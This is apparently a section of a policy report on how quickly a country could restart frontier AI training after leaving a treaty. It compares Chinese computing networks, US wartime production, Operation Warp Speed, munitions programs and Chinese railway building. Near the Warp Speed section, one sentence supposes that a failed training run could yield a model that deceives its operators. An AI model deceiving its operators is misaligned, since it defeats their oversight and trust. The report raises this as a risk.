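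On July 31 the planning agency gave a larger figure, 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in computing by 2030, and said that companies would provide most of it, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). 刘 (2026), in *十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*, adds that the figure is an estimate by unnamed "relevant institutions". In September the industry ministry published a plan for 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in all information infrastructure by 2030, with a target of 9,800 exaflops, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). These sums overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice.

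All of them are projections or targets. In late August the planning agency was still working out how to finance the six networks, Caixin reported. Bank of China and its partners have pledged at least 300 billion yuan to the computing industry by 2030. That pledge is firmer, but it still depends on finding projects that banks will finance. The first phase of a project can also be a small part of its planned cost. One project in Langfang, near Beijing, has a planned cost of 26.2 billion yuan and a first phase of 3 billion, according to Economic Information Daily's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026).

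The spending is also modest by American standards. Two trillion yuan over five years is about $60 billion a year, while Trivium China puts American hyperscalers' capital spending at $760 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese construction is cheaper, but not by enough to close the gap.

The network may help a restart most by providing information. By March 2026 a national platform was monitoring about 72 percent of AI capacity. Officials could use it to find chips quickly, though monitoring a private company's cluster does not give them control of it.

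### Training one model at several sites

Sending separate jobs to whichever data center is free is fairly easy, and the platform already sells computing that way. Supporters of the network sometimes suggest that it could also combine distant centers into one giant computer, but training a single frontier model across centers is much harder because the sites must keep exchanging updates to the model.

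Consider a model with a trillion parameters, divided between two sites that each hold a full copy. After every training step each site sends the other its proposed changes, at two bytes per parameter:

transfer time = parameters × 2 bytes × 8 bits ÷ link speed

That is 16 trillion bits. A link of 400 gigabits a second takes 40 seconds to carry them, and a link of 1.6 terabits a second takes 10. Distance adds little delay, since a signal crosses 2,000 kilometers of fiber in about 10 milliseconds. The constraint is bandwidth, and engineers can add more by running many channels in parallel on the same fiber.

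Data centers training a model together can also exchange updates less often. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers showed with a method called DiLoCo that small models could learn well when sites synchronized only about once every 500 steps. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centers, using its own chips and network. Training across sites is therefore possible, at least for a company with matching hardware and excellent links. It would be much harder across Chinese centers that use incompatible chips from rival makers.

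The most frequently cited Chinese evidence is the Future Network Test Facility, a research network with 55,000 kilometers of fiber linking 40 cities. It passed its official acceptance review in December 2025. News outlets reported that distant data centers working together over the network reached 98 percent of the efficiency of a single center.

The network's most easily checked result is a transfer of 72 terabytes of telescope data over about 1,000 kilometers in 1.6 hours, which works out to 100 gigabits a second. The same accounts said the ordinary internet would have taken 699 days, but that assumes a connection of about 10 megabits a second, slower than many homes have. At 100 gigabits a second, the exchange in the example above would take 160 seconds after every step, ten times as long as the 16 seconds the project's chief scientist gave for a typical step.

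The test therefore demonstrated the fast, dependable long-distance data transfer that distributed training needs. Judging the 98 percent figure requires knowing how many chips each site used, how large the model was and how often the sites exchanged updates. A few hundred chips training a small model might reach that figure, but this would prove little about how 500,000 chips would perform.

Government documents treat the technology as unfinished. MIIT's *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* (2025) asked companies to develop systems that could manage at least five centers together by 2026. It also set a goal of 30 days of stable training on clusters of about 10,000 chips, whereas the example run in this comparison lasts 58 days on 500,000. According to Yicai's summary (November 26, 2026), a plan issued that month by three agencies would add 400- and 800-gigabit links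 between hubs but still refers to "exploring" trials of computing networks.

### What spare power and empty halls are worth

Abundant electricity would help China most by making up for weaker chips. If Chinese chips needed 2.5 times as much power as H100s for the same work, the 58-day run would draw about 1.75 gigawatts and use 2.4 terawatt-hours. At Inner Mongolia's price, that electricity would cost about 850 million yuan ($125 million), a small sum compared with the cost of the chips. An American developer could also afford the electricity but might wait years for a grid connection.

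Counting the idle centers overstates how useful they would be. Matching the example cluster would take 500 centers with 1,000 chips each, even if every chip were as good as an H100. Moving the chips to one site would solve the network problem but make the old buildings unnecessary. Older halls also have wiring and cooling for racks of a few kilowatts, while modern AI racks can draw more than ten times as much. A restart could reuse the land, the substation and the grid connection, but these are most valuable at the large inland sites, which have the fewest empty halls.

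China's faster grid connections would help it most if both countries had plenty of chips but no site large enough for them. The American example in the previous section took 44 months without emergency help. A Chinese site that took 18 months, as SenseTime's much smaller one did, would be ready about two years earlier. U.S. emergency orders could shrink that lead to a few months or erase it, since they shorten the American example's timeline to as little as 14 months.

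## What did American war production in the 1940s show about speed?

American war production took about three and a half years to climb from President Roosevelt's first large orders to its peak, and nearly half of that time had passed before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. American industry did change direction in a wartime emergency, and people who expect Washington to restart AI training quickly after leaving a treaty can cite this as evidence. But industry first had to build factories, and the government took years to work out who should get scarce metal.

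### From the first orders to the peak

France and Britain started the buildup. By 1940 they had ordered more than 6,000 American aircraft and put $72 million into American aircraft factories. By one estimate, this brought the later expansion forward by a year. On May 16, 1940, six days after Germany invaded France, Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year. A hundred days later the government had ordered 343 aircraft. Congress was still debating whether to relax limits on profits and let companies write off new factories over five years instead of twenty. The write-off passed a Senate committee by 11 votes to 10 (Gropman, 1996, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*).

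| Date | Event | Months after Roosevelt's call |
|---|---|---|
| August 1940 | Washington creates the Defense Plant Corporation | 3 |
| April 1941 | Ford breaks ground at Willow Run | 11 |
| December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor | 19 |
| January 1942 | Roosevelt creates the War Production Board | 20 |
| February 1942 | The last civilian car leaves the line | 21 |
| September 1942 | Willow Run completes its first bomber | 28 |
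| July 1943 | The Controlled Materials Plan takes full effect | 37 |
| Late 1943 to early 1944 | Munitions output peaks | 42–46 |

American factories made 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. An index in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* puts aircraft output in 1941 at more than six times its 1939 level, and shipbuilding at nearly four times. Steel output only doubled over the whole war, and about 70 percent of that increase had come by 1941.

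The United States began by building factories, whereas Germany at first got more weapons out of its existing factories. The American approach delayed output but allowed a much higher peak. A country leaving an AI treaty would face a similar choice between training models immediately in its existing data centers and building a larger site that would be ready later.

### The end of civilian cars

Cars and appliances competed with weapons for steel until the United States entered the war. In July 1941 Leon Henderson, who ran the federal office for prices and civilian supply, ordered car companies to cut future production. The industrialists at the Office of Production Management, another of Roosevelt's agencies, thought the decision was theirs. Roosevelt had to settle the dispute, and he took civilian supply away from Henderson.

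The argument ended within weeks of Pearl Harbor. Donald Nelson, the former Sears executive who ran the new War Production Board, stopped civilian car production in one of his first orders, and the last car came off the line on February 10, 1942. The car industry went on to produce about a fifth of American war output, including more than half of the aircraft engines.

Converting the plants took longer than stopping them. When Ford prepared to make Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines, it had only a tenth of the tools it needed. The car companies' managers, engineers and suppliers were often more useful than their machines.

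### Why priority ratings failed

The War Production Board was at least the fifth body Roosevelt had set up since August 1939 to organize industry. It could make any producer accept war orders, requisition property and decide who got raw materials. However, its chairman, Donald Nelson, left buying to the army and navy, and soon also gave them control over most military priorities. They made some poor choices, such as having locomotive factories make tanks when the country needed locomotives more.

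Officials handed out priority ratings without checking whether there was enough metal for all the orders. Everyone wanted the top rating, A-1. When too many orders had it, officials created A-1-A, and then a scale from A-1-A to A-1-J. When too many orders had high ratings on that scale too, they put an AA band above it, and the system broke down.

The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) replaced this contest with quotas for carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminum, which nearly every weapon contained. Manufacturers listed how much of each metal their products required. The board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each government buyer a share, which the buyer divided among its contractors. An account from the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) describes quarterly allotments to fourteen "claimant agencies", including the army, the navy and the Office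 of Civilian Supply.

Suppose mills could supply 100 tons of copper in a quarter and the agencies wanted 150. With ratings alone, all the copper would go to the highest-ranked orders, and a factory with a lower rating might have finished tank hulls but no wiring. Under the plan, the army might get 50 tons and would schedule only as many tanks as it could wire.

The plan worked better than ratings, but it came too late to explain most of the growth. It took partial effect in April 1943 and full effect that July, a few months before production peaked. Shipbuilding had already reached eleven times its 1939 level by 1942. The economist Hugh Rockoff notes this timing in *The Paradox of Planning in World War II* (1996).

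The War Production Board grew to about 20,000 staff. An AI restart would involve only a few projects competing for chips, transformers and turbines, so a small office could probably allocate the supplies. But a president who gave every AI project a DX rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act, would repeat the 1941 mistake of giving out too many top-priority ratings.

### Public factories and cost-plus contracts

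Manufacturers did not want to pay for factories that might be worthless when the war ended. The federal Defense Plant Corporation paid for plants, kept ownership of them, and leased them to companies, which ran them and could buy them after the war. As American Affairs explains, the government bore the risk that demand would vanish, while the company remained responsible for running the plant well. By the end of the war, the federal government owned about 90 percent of the country's aircraft manufacturing capacity. *Public Factories* (2026) places these plants in a long American tradition of government-owned production, in farming and healthcare as well as defense.

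Most aircraft contracts paid the company's audited costs plus a fixed fee. The law capped the fee at 7 percent of the expected cost, and the Army Air Forces usually paid 4. If a bomber was expected to cost $200,000 but cost $240,000, the company would get $248,000, including a fee of $8,000. The company had little reason to save money, but it could start work before anyone knew how to price the product. From March 1942, Nelson had officials negotiate contracts instead of inviting bids, which saved a lot of time.

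An AI company restarting after a treaty would run a similar risk, because a new agreement might ban its cluster before it earned back its cost. A public lease could remove that risk. The risk would also be smaller than for a bomber plant, since the chips could go back to serving customers. Even in the 1940s, companies reused more of their wartime plants and equipment than one might expect. Mason points out in *Guns and Ice Cream* that civilian output rose by about a third in 1946, which would have been impossible without them.

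### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, was the most famous of the new factories. Ford executive Charles Sorensen promised it would build one B-24 four-engine bomber every hour. According to a *Chronology* of the plant, the army issued letters of intent on February 21, 1941. Ford broke ground on April 18 and finished the first bomber almost 17 months later, on September 10, 1942.

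Reaching the planned rate took another year and a half. When Ford took on the B-24, drawings existed for only about 80 percent of the aircraft, and some contradicted each other. Ford's engineers redrew the whole bomber, turning 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000 that inexperienced workers could follow. The military then kept changing the design, and each change meant altering the assembly line. By 1943 critics were calling the plant "Will it Run", according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a history by The Henry Ford museum.

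Housing was another problem. In August 1942 the state police evicted workers camping in unsanitary conditions near the plant, and the first public housing for them did not open until February 1943. In April Ford agreed to move some of the work to other manufacturers. That August the Army Air Forces confronted the company over its missed schedules.

Willow Run reached about one bomber an hour in the spring of 1944, three years after groundbreaking. By June its workforce had fallen to 28,411, a third below the peak of a year earlier, partly because subcontractors were doing more of the work. The government cut its orders later that year because it wanted the newer B-29 instead. The plant made 8,685 bombers in all, including 1,893 that it shipped as kits for other factories to assemble.

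### Liberty ships

Shipyards reached high output sooner, mainly because their product was simpler. The Liberty ship was a cargo vessel based on a British design, with an old-fashioned steam engine that many factories could make. The federal Maritime Commission paid for most of the new yards. Workers welded large sections separately, and cranes then lifted them onto the hull.

The first Liberty ship, the *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days from the laying of its keel in April 1941 to delivery that December. By the end of 1942 the average build time was under two months, and in 1943 it was about six weeks. A yard in Richmond, California, launched the *Robert E. Peary* in less than five days in November 1942, but that was a publicity stunt, and workers had prepared many of the parts in advance. American yards built 2,710 Liberty ships. Some of the welded hulls cracked, especially in cold water, and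 a few ships broke in two.

### Where the gains came from

Economists long treated the Liberty ships as a standard example of learning by doing, in which workers and managers become more productive by repeating a job. Peter Thompson, in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), found that earlier studies had left out the equipment that yards kept adding after they opened. This investment explained a large part of the gain that others had credited to learning. Lower quality explained a smaller part, since ships built in a hurry were more likely to crack.

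The aircraft studies had a different flaw. The government gave more orders to plants that were already productive, so a plant that had been better from the start could appear to have learned from experience. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, avoided much of this problem by using changes in orders that came from shifts in military strategy. If the generals wanted more fighters and fewer trainers, every fighter plant was likely to get more orders, whether or not it was efficient.

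In monthly records from 61 plants, Ilzetzki found that a 1 percent rise in orders raised output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year. If that held for larger changes, a plant whose orders doubled would become about a quarter more productive. The effect was 60 to 100 percent larger in plants already using their equipment heavily. Those plants adopted assembly-line methods, sent work to subcontractors and did more to reduce absences.

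Costs also fell for reasons unrelated to any plant's orders. Across a wide range of American weapons, experience and general improvement over time seem to have contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

Such gains would help an AI restart mainly where crews repeated a task many times, such as wiring thousands of similar racks. A single frontier training run is more like building the first ship than the five-hundredth. Engineers can learn from smaller practice runs, but these also take time.

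### Business or government?

Historians disagree about who deserves the credit. Arthur Herman's *Freedom's Forge* (2012) gives it to businessmen such as William Knudsen, who left the presidency of General Motors to organize war production, and the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser. In Herman's account, they succeeded because Washington mostly let them work their own way. Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* (2016) emphasizes public investment, government-owned plants and military officers who supervised contracts closely. Wilson also describes how business groups campaigned during the war to claim credit for private enterprise.

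Robert Higgs, an economist critical of big government, agrees that taxpayers carried much of the risk, but doubts that the war made Americans prosperous. In *Wartime Prosperity?* (1992), he argues that the official growth figures are misleading because they value munitions at prices the government controlled. This is a good reason to judge the speed of mobilization by counting ships and aircraft instead.

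The evidence that public money sped up war production is stronger than the evidence that public planning did. Companies hesitated in 1940 until the federal government changed the tax and contract rules and began paying for factories. Most of the growth then came while the priority system was in disarray. A working paper from the Roosevelt Institute (2020) argues that parts of industry became a planned economy only because nothing else could redirect them fast enough. That argument fits the end of car production better than it fits the Controlled Materials Plan. Gropman thinks the whole effort could have been faster, and blames overlapping agencies and Roosevelt's reluctance to put one person in charge.

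### How far the comparison holds

The Depression had left the United States with unused workers and factories. Gropman counts five million unemployed at the end of 1941, while Ilzetzki describes the economy as close to full employment by then. The difference depends partly on whether people in federal work-relief programs count as unemployed. Either way, the country had plenty of spare capacity in 1940. An AI restart would also have some, since the government could take chips away from inference. But few engineers with frontier experience would be unemployed, unless the treaty had put them out of work.

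War production could also draw on thousands of metalworking firms. International Silver switched from tableware to surgical instruments, automatic rifles and gasoline bombs. No comparable firm could switch to making advanced AI chips, which come from a few highly specialized factories. A country that had lost its chips would be in a worse position than the United States was in 1940, whatever powers its government had.

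If the chips were still in place, converting an inference data center to training should be much easier than converting car plants was. Its operators would have to clear customers' jobs, load the training software, test the cluster and perhaps restore its fast network links. That should usually take less than the two to four months needed to install and test chips at a new site.

Designs are harder to compare. Shipyards could copy an existing ship, and even Ford had a flying B-24 to study. An AI company could repeat its last permitted training run fairly reliably, but a model larger than any before it might fail in ways nobody had seen. It might also have faults as hard to spot as a weak weld, and the engineers would be under pressure to finish.

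Public support was far from complete even during the war. Strikes continued despite no-strike pledges, and surveys in the spring of 1942 suggested that some 17 million Americans opposed the war in some way. A president leaving an AI treaty might have even less support, particularly if voters still feared the technology. The political situation would then be closer to that of the summer of 1941, when Roosevelt was unwilling to ask civilians to give up new cars. The oceans also protected American factories from bombing, whereas the 2025 draft treaty would allow attacks on a restarted AI project as a last resort.

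The wait for the first unit is a better guide to breakout time than the production rates of 1943 and 1944, because a country leaving a treaty would need one trained model rather than thousands of copies. That wait was eight months for the *Patrick Henry* and almost 17 months for the first Willow Run bomber, counting from groundbreaking. Both are within the range for building a large AI site today.

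## What did Operation Warp Speed show about speed?

Operation Warp Speed, the American program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, took 210 days from its announcement to the first authorized vaccine. The first Liberty ship took slightly longer from keel-laying to delivery. But when the program began, companies were already testing vaccines on people. A later effort to make more artillery shells depended on new and rebuilt factories, and after four years it had reached little more than a third of its target.

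### From launch to first doses

The Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020. They wanted 300 million vaccine doses, the first by January 2021, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use on December 11, 2020, and vaccination began three days later.

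By mid-October 2020 the government had committed at least $10 billion to six vaccines, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). The total reached at least $20 billion by March 2021. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) shows that each company's first production order was for 100 million doses.

| Company | Type of vaccine | Order | Payment before authorization | US authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
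| Pfizer–BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion, July 2020 | No | December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion, August 2020 | Yes | December 18, 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | $1 billion, August 2020 | Yes | February 27, 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion, October 2020 | Yes | Never |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion, July 2020 | Yes | July 2022 |
| Sanofi–GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion, July 2020 | Yes | Never |

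More than half the value of these orders, $4.6 billion out of $8.75 billion, was for vaccines that Americans could not get in the first year of vaccination.

### How the program saved time

Officials expected some candidates to fail, so they backed two of each of three types. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce a piece of the virus, a viral-vector vaccine delivers such instructions inside a harmless virus, and a protein vaccine contains the piece itself. If each candidate had a 50 percent chance of success and they failed independently, the chance that all six would fail would be under 2 percent. If the two vaccines of each type always succeeded or failed together, but the types were independent of one another, that chance would be 12.5 percent.

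Companies also overlapped steps that they normally take in sequence. One told GAO that it spent three weeks reviewing mid-stage trial data before starting the final, largest trial, instead of the usual six months. Every company that had begun its final trial by January 2021 did so before its first trial had finished. One company skipped the search for the smallest effective dose, accepting that it might use more vaccine per person than necessary. All six still tested safety in small groups first, and the FDA waited for results from the final trials. The first two authorized vaccines were about 95 percent effective.

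Factories started production during the trials. BARDA, the HHS agency that develops emergency medicines, had reserved space in vaccine plants through awards worth nearly $900 million to two partners. It invited no other bids because it feared that private buyers would take the space first, according to Citeline's *How BARDA Locked Up COVID-19 Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity For Operation Warp Speed*.

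The production contracts then moved most of the remaining risk to the government. The government paid Moderna $12.25 a dose as the company met milestones, plus $3 a dose if the FDA authorized the vaccine by January 31, 2021. It could cancel the contract if the vaccine failed to win authorization. Janssen would get full payment for finished doses even if it had to abandon its vaccine.

The military negotiated these contracts for HHS and helped run the supply chain. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory expansions, helped companies get state and local permits, and sped up equipment shipments. Officials arranged for 16 Defense Department staff to fill quality-control jobs at two plants, and the State Department expedited visas for foreign technicians who installed machines.

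One plant was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had taken a week before the pandemic. By December 2020 officials had put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts under the Defense Production Act, and companies generally told GAO that the ratings kept materials coming.

### Why pay for doses that might go to waste?

If a vaccine works, the government will buy the doses anyway, so ordering early costs extra only if it fails. Early production is worth the money when

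chance of success × months gained × value of a month > chance of failure × cost of the doses

Suppose 100 million doses cost $1.5 billion, the vaccine has a 50 percent chance of working, and producing it early makes it available three months sooner. If each month is worth $10 billion to the country, the expected gain is $15 billion and the expected waste is $750 million. Ordering the doses early would make sense even if the vaccine had only a 5 percent chance of working. The estimate of $10 billion a month is probably low, since one relief law in March 2020 provided more than $2 trillion.

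### What the program inherited

Accounts of Operation Warp Speed often credit it with work done before it began. IFP, for example, writes that thanks to the program, the first COVID vaccine took nine months instead of the usual ten years for a new drug. Counted back from the first authorization, those nine months began in mid-March 2020, two months before the program existed.

Scientists already knew from research on the earlier coronaviruses SARS and MERS which part of the virus to target, and they had worked on mRNA for decades. In 2013 the Pentagon's research agency gave Moderna a grant of up to $24.6 million to develop its mRNA technology. All six companies told GAO that previous work on their type of vaccine helped with steps they would normally have to do for each new product. One already had more than ten animal safety studies to rely on.

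Pfizer, which finished first, took no development money from the program. It accepted an advance order at $19.50 a dose, payable on delivery after authorization. The order guaranteed a buyer, and Pfizer also benefited from a priority rating, but its vaccine would probably have been authorized at about the same time without the program.

Moderna depended much more on public money, including $430 million HHS awarded it in April 2020 for trials and development. In March 2021 Moderna and Janssen supplied nearly half of the doses the government distributed each week. The program's clearest effect was therefore to increase the early supply of vaccine rather than to produce the first vaccine sooner.

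A country that left an AI treaty after one year would also still have recent methods and practiced teams. If it left after ten years, it might have to redo some of the preparation that vaccine makers could skip in 2020.

### Missed targets and side effects

By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the 300 million. Output then rose from an average of 8 million doses a week to 24 million, and the total reached 226 million by March 29. At that pace it would have passed 300 million around April 20.

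The vaccination campaign had separate problems. Some states did not know how many doses were coming or when, and local health departments had little part in federal planning. In January 2021 the health secretary extended the vaccination recommendation to everyone over 65 before more doses were available.

The worst manufacturing failure was at Emergent BioSolutions, which made the active ingredients for both Janssen's and AstraZeneca's vaccines at one Baltimore plant. The company had trouble hiring, and military quality-control staff stayed two months longer than planned. A mix-up between the two vaccines, revealed in March 2021, ruined up to 15 million doses' worth of Janssen's vaccine. The FDA halted production at the plant in April.

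Priority ratings also made supplies scarcer for other patients. Officials told GAO that the vaccine orders were beginning to crowd out makers of other lifesaving medicines and the seasonal flu vaccine. Janssen warned that companies might hoard materials for fear of losing them to a rated order. HHS replied that worldwide demand, not the ratings, was the main cause of shortages, and both explanations are plausible.

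### Artillery shells after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US Army set out to raise its production of 155 mm artillery shells from about 14,000 a month to 100,000 by October 2025. In March 2026 it was making 36,000 a month, according to a Pentagon inspector general's report described in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). Vandiver (2026) reports in Stars and Stripes that the Army spent $4.5 billion on the shells between the invasion and September 2025.

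Metal shell bodies were the limiting step because a metalworks must make each one before another plant can fill it with explosive (Army Times, 2026).

| Plant making shell bodies | Planned per month | Actual, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |

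Official figures for total output differ, but all are far below the target. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that an Army official put output at 56,000 in February 2026. The inspector general's figure of 36,000 is fully accounted for by the two Pennsylvania plants, so it may leave out the Canadian shells.

General Dynamics won the Mesquite contract in November 2022 without competition and opened the plant in May 2024. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) describes how the company adapted machinery designed for an older, shorter and lighter shell. Army officials knew the process was unproven but expected it to be faster than ordering new equipment. The company began missing milestones within seven months. After $469 million in spending, the plant had not made one acceptable shell body.

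The Army now wants 20,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite and another 9,000 from other suppliers by December 2028. If every plant then met its goal, the Army would reach 100,000 a month, more than three years late. It is also expanding the plants that fill shells to 140,000 a month by the end of 2027, but the expansion won't help until the Army has enough bodies to fill.

As late as June 2025, the Army expected to miss its deadline by only a few months, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). An AI developer or utility might be just as optimistic in estimating how soon it could be ready after a treaty.

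The vaccine and shell programs both used public money and noncompetitive contracts, and took risks on unproven production. But the vaccine program could succeed even if three of its six candidates failed, while the shell program relied on one new plant for 30 percent of its output.

### Missiles and cold production lines

The missiles that Washington sent to Ukraine are better evidence of what happens when a manufacturer stops making something for years. Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, compares four Army-managed missiles. The government signed contracts quickly for all four, but output rose mainly for those the Army had been buying steadily before the war.

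Production of the PAC-3 MSE, the most advanced interceptor for the Patriot air-defense system, more than doubled from 2022 to 2024. The Army had bought over 1,000 of them since 2015, and the manufacturer had begun expanding its factory in 2019. Output of GMLRS guided rockets rose 40 percent, also after large earlier orders. Output of the Javelin antitank missile, whose production line had been barely active, rose only 14 percent.

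The Stinger antiaircraft missile did worst. The United States had not bought one for itself in 18 years. The Army received money on May 1, 2022, and awarded a $624 million contract by the end of the month, but expected no deliveries until at least mid-2026. Some parts of the missile's guidance system were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign them. Most of the workers who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired.

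Loidolt studied only four missiles and did not choose them at random, so they can't prove a rule. But the mechanism is convincing, because regular orders keep suppliers in business and expose problems early. An AI company that trained nothing for a decade would resemble the Stinger manufacturer. A treaty that allowed smaller training runs would leave the company in a better position but would also shorten breakout time.

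The munitions orders of 2026 are too recent to judge by their output. Renshaw's *Pressure mounts on US defense executives to boost weapons production* (2026) reports that executives faced pressure in July to speed up production after long conflicts had used large numbers of missiles. GAO found in November that the Pentagon still had no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to its needs, according to Peck's *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns* (2026).

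### Would an AI restart meet the same conditions?

Operation Warp Speed had a clear product, willing companies, ready money, a single federal command and few permits to wait for. The shell program had much the same advantages, so they are probably necessary for speed but not sufficient. The shell program lacked a proven production method at its main new plant and a backup if that plant failed.

An AI restart would have a fairly clear product if the government asked for a run of a given size, such as the 10^27 operations in the earlier example. A demand for a model better than China's would be much vaguer, because nobody could know in advance what would satisfy it. The vaccine program also had the FDA to judge whether a product was good enough to use. No comparable agency approves AI models against an accepted safety standard.

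Willing companies should be the easiest condition to meet, though they might ask for legal protection, as vaccine makers had against most injury claims.

The government would probably have enough money for a single run but not for a new site. According to Gillett's *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (2026), OpenAI's Abilene campus alone should cost well over $40 billion. That is about twice what Washington had committed to the whole vaccine program by March 2021. Renting existing chips for the example run would cost about $1.4 billion. The largest technology companies could pay for either the site or the run without waiting for Congress.

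A single command would be harder to arrange. Moncef Slaoui, a former drug executive, oversaw the science of Operation Warp Speed, and General Gustave Perna ran its logistics. They had the most authority in the factories and the least in the states, where much of the early confusion arose. A federal AI coordinator would face the same limit with counties, state regulators and utilities.

Permits would hardly affect a restart in an existing data center, but a new gigawatt site would need many more of them than a vaccine plant expansion did.

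Backing several projects at once would take more time as well as more money. Splitting the example cluster between two competing runs would lengthen each from 58 days to about 116. The government could hedge with less delay and expense by testing designs on small clusters first, or by keeping a second team ready to take over if the main run failed.

A failed AI training run could also do more harm than a failed vaccine. Regulators can keep a failed vaccine off the market, so the government loses the money it spent on unused doses. A failed AI run might produce a model that deceives its operators or helps someone build a weapon, and the government would have to include that harm in its expected losses. Engineers could save time by testing partly trained models during the run, much as vaccine companies overlapped trials. But if the government also dropped the final tests before release, it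 would remove the safeguard that Operation Warp Speed kept.

### Calls for a "Warp Speed" for AI

Several proposals cite the vaccine program as a model. *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, a 2025 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, aims at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human mental work, but admits that the term is hard to define. That is a serious problem for the analogy, because the vaccine contracts specified how many doses the government would get and at what price.

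IFP's plan for special compute zones is a better match because it concerns things the government can order and count. But the plan's priority ratings for gas turbines and transformers could have harmful side effects, as the vaccine program did on other medicines. IFP (2025) also recommended these ratings in a submission to the government.

The Energy Department has a similarly named program for power supply. In *Energy Department Launches Speed to Power Initiative, Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects*, the department promises to work with companies and others to identify large grid projects. Operation Warp Speed went further by paying for production before anyone knew whether the program would need the product.

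The equivalent for an AI restart would be to buy transformers for a reserve site while the treaty was still in force. Suppose they cost $200 million, have a 10 percent chance of being needed, and would let training start six months sooner. The purchase makes sense if the government values those six months at more than $1.8 billion, or $300 million a month. Unlike a failed vaccine, unused transformers could be resold, and the threshold would be lower if utilities bought them, even at a discount.

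## Why did China build railways, solar plants and pandemic supplies so quickly?

China built railways, solar plants and emergency hospitals quickly, mainly because it repeated designs that already worked, credit was cheap, and officials gained from visible results. The state's role varied a lot. A ministry planned the railways line by line, while private companies competing for mostly foreign customers created the solar industry. Much of this experience would help China build data centers and power lines after leaving an AI treaty, but less of it would help train a frontier model.

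### High-speed rail

In 2004 the State Council approved a plan for 12,000 kilometers of high-speed railway by 2020. It raised the target to 16,000 in 2008, partly to stimulate the economy, and to 30,000 in 2016. Builders exceeded every target. In the table, the lengths up to 2016 come from chinadata.live's *China High-Speed Railway Mileage*, and the last two come from Xinhua's *China's high-speed rail lines top 37,900 km at end of 2020* (2021) and *China's railway mileage tops 165,000 km* (2026).

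| End of year | Kilometers | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 672 | Opening of the Beijing–Tianjin line |
| 2010 | 5,133 | Stimulus spending at its height |
| 2011 | 6,601 | Collision near Wenzhou |
| 2012 | 9,356 | Completion of the Beijing–Guangzhou line |
| 2016 | 22,980 | New target of 30,000 for 2020 |
| 2020 | 37,900 | Target beaten by a quarter |
| 2025 | 50,400 | Growth of almost 7 km a day since 2020 |

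California's voters approved a high-speed line in November 2008, three months after the Beijing–Tianjin line opened. It still carries no passengers.

The fullest account of how China built its high-speed railways so quickly is the World Bank's *China's High-Speed Rail Development* (Lawrence, Bullock and Liu, 2019). The bank helped finance about 2,600 kilometers of the lines, so it had some reason to present them favorably. The report gives much of the credit to a long-term plan that the government did not cut back after approving it. Contractors expected steady work, so they bought specialized machines and moved them from one project to the next. Designers used the same specifications for track, bridges and tunnels everywhere. Builders usually started work less than a year after the feasibility study began.

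Each line belongs to a joint venture between the national railway and the provinces the line crosses. The partners typically put up half the money and borrow the rest, mostly from state banks. Provinces often contribute land as their share, so the provincial government that has to clear the land also owns part of the railway. Engineers also put much of the track on viaducts, which take up less farmland and displace fewer people. Land and resettlement came to less than 8 percent of project costs.

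Project managers usually stayed for the whole project. At one construction company, they could earn a bonus of up to 150 percent of their basic salary, depending on safety, quality, punctuality and other measures.

In China, a rail line for 350 km/h trains cost about $20.6 million per kilometer, at least 40 percent less than in Europe, though the European figure is based on only ten lines. The estimate for California was as high as $56 million per kilometer, according to the World Bank (2014). Lower wages explain part of the difference, and mass production to standard designs probably explains much of the rest.

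### Learning from foreign train makers

In 2004, Chinese companies could not yet build reliable high-speed trains, so the railway ministry used the size of its orders to get the technology from abroad. Foreign bidders first had to sign technology-transfer agreements with Chinese manufacturers, and they had to hand over later improvements too, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese High-Speed Rail Leapfrog Development*. Alstom, Bombardier and a group led by Kawasaki won the first contracts, and Siemens joined a year later. They built most of the trains in China with local partners.

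Accounts differ on how much the Chinese learned this way. Jia Limin, a professor who led the national rail innovation program, told Hu that China could have achieved nothing without the foreign companies, but that they would not share their core technology. In 2006 the government mobilized more than 10,000 experts to develop its own technology, and the Beijing–Shanghai line opened five years later.

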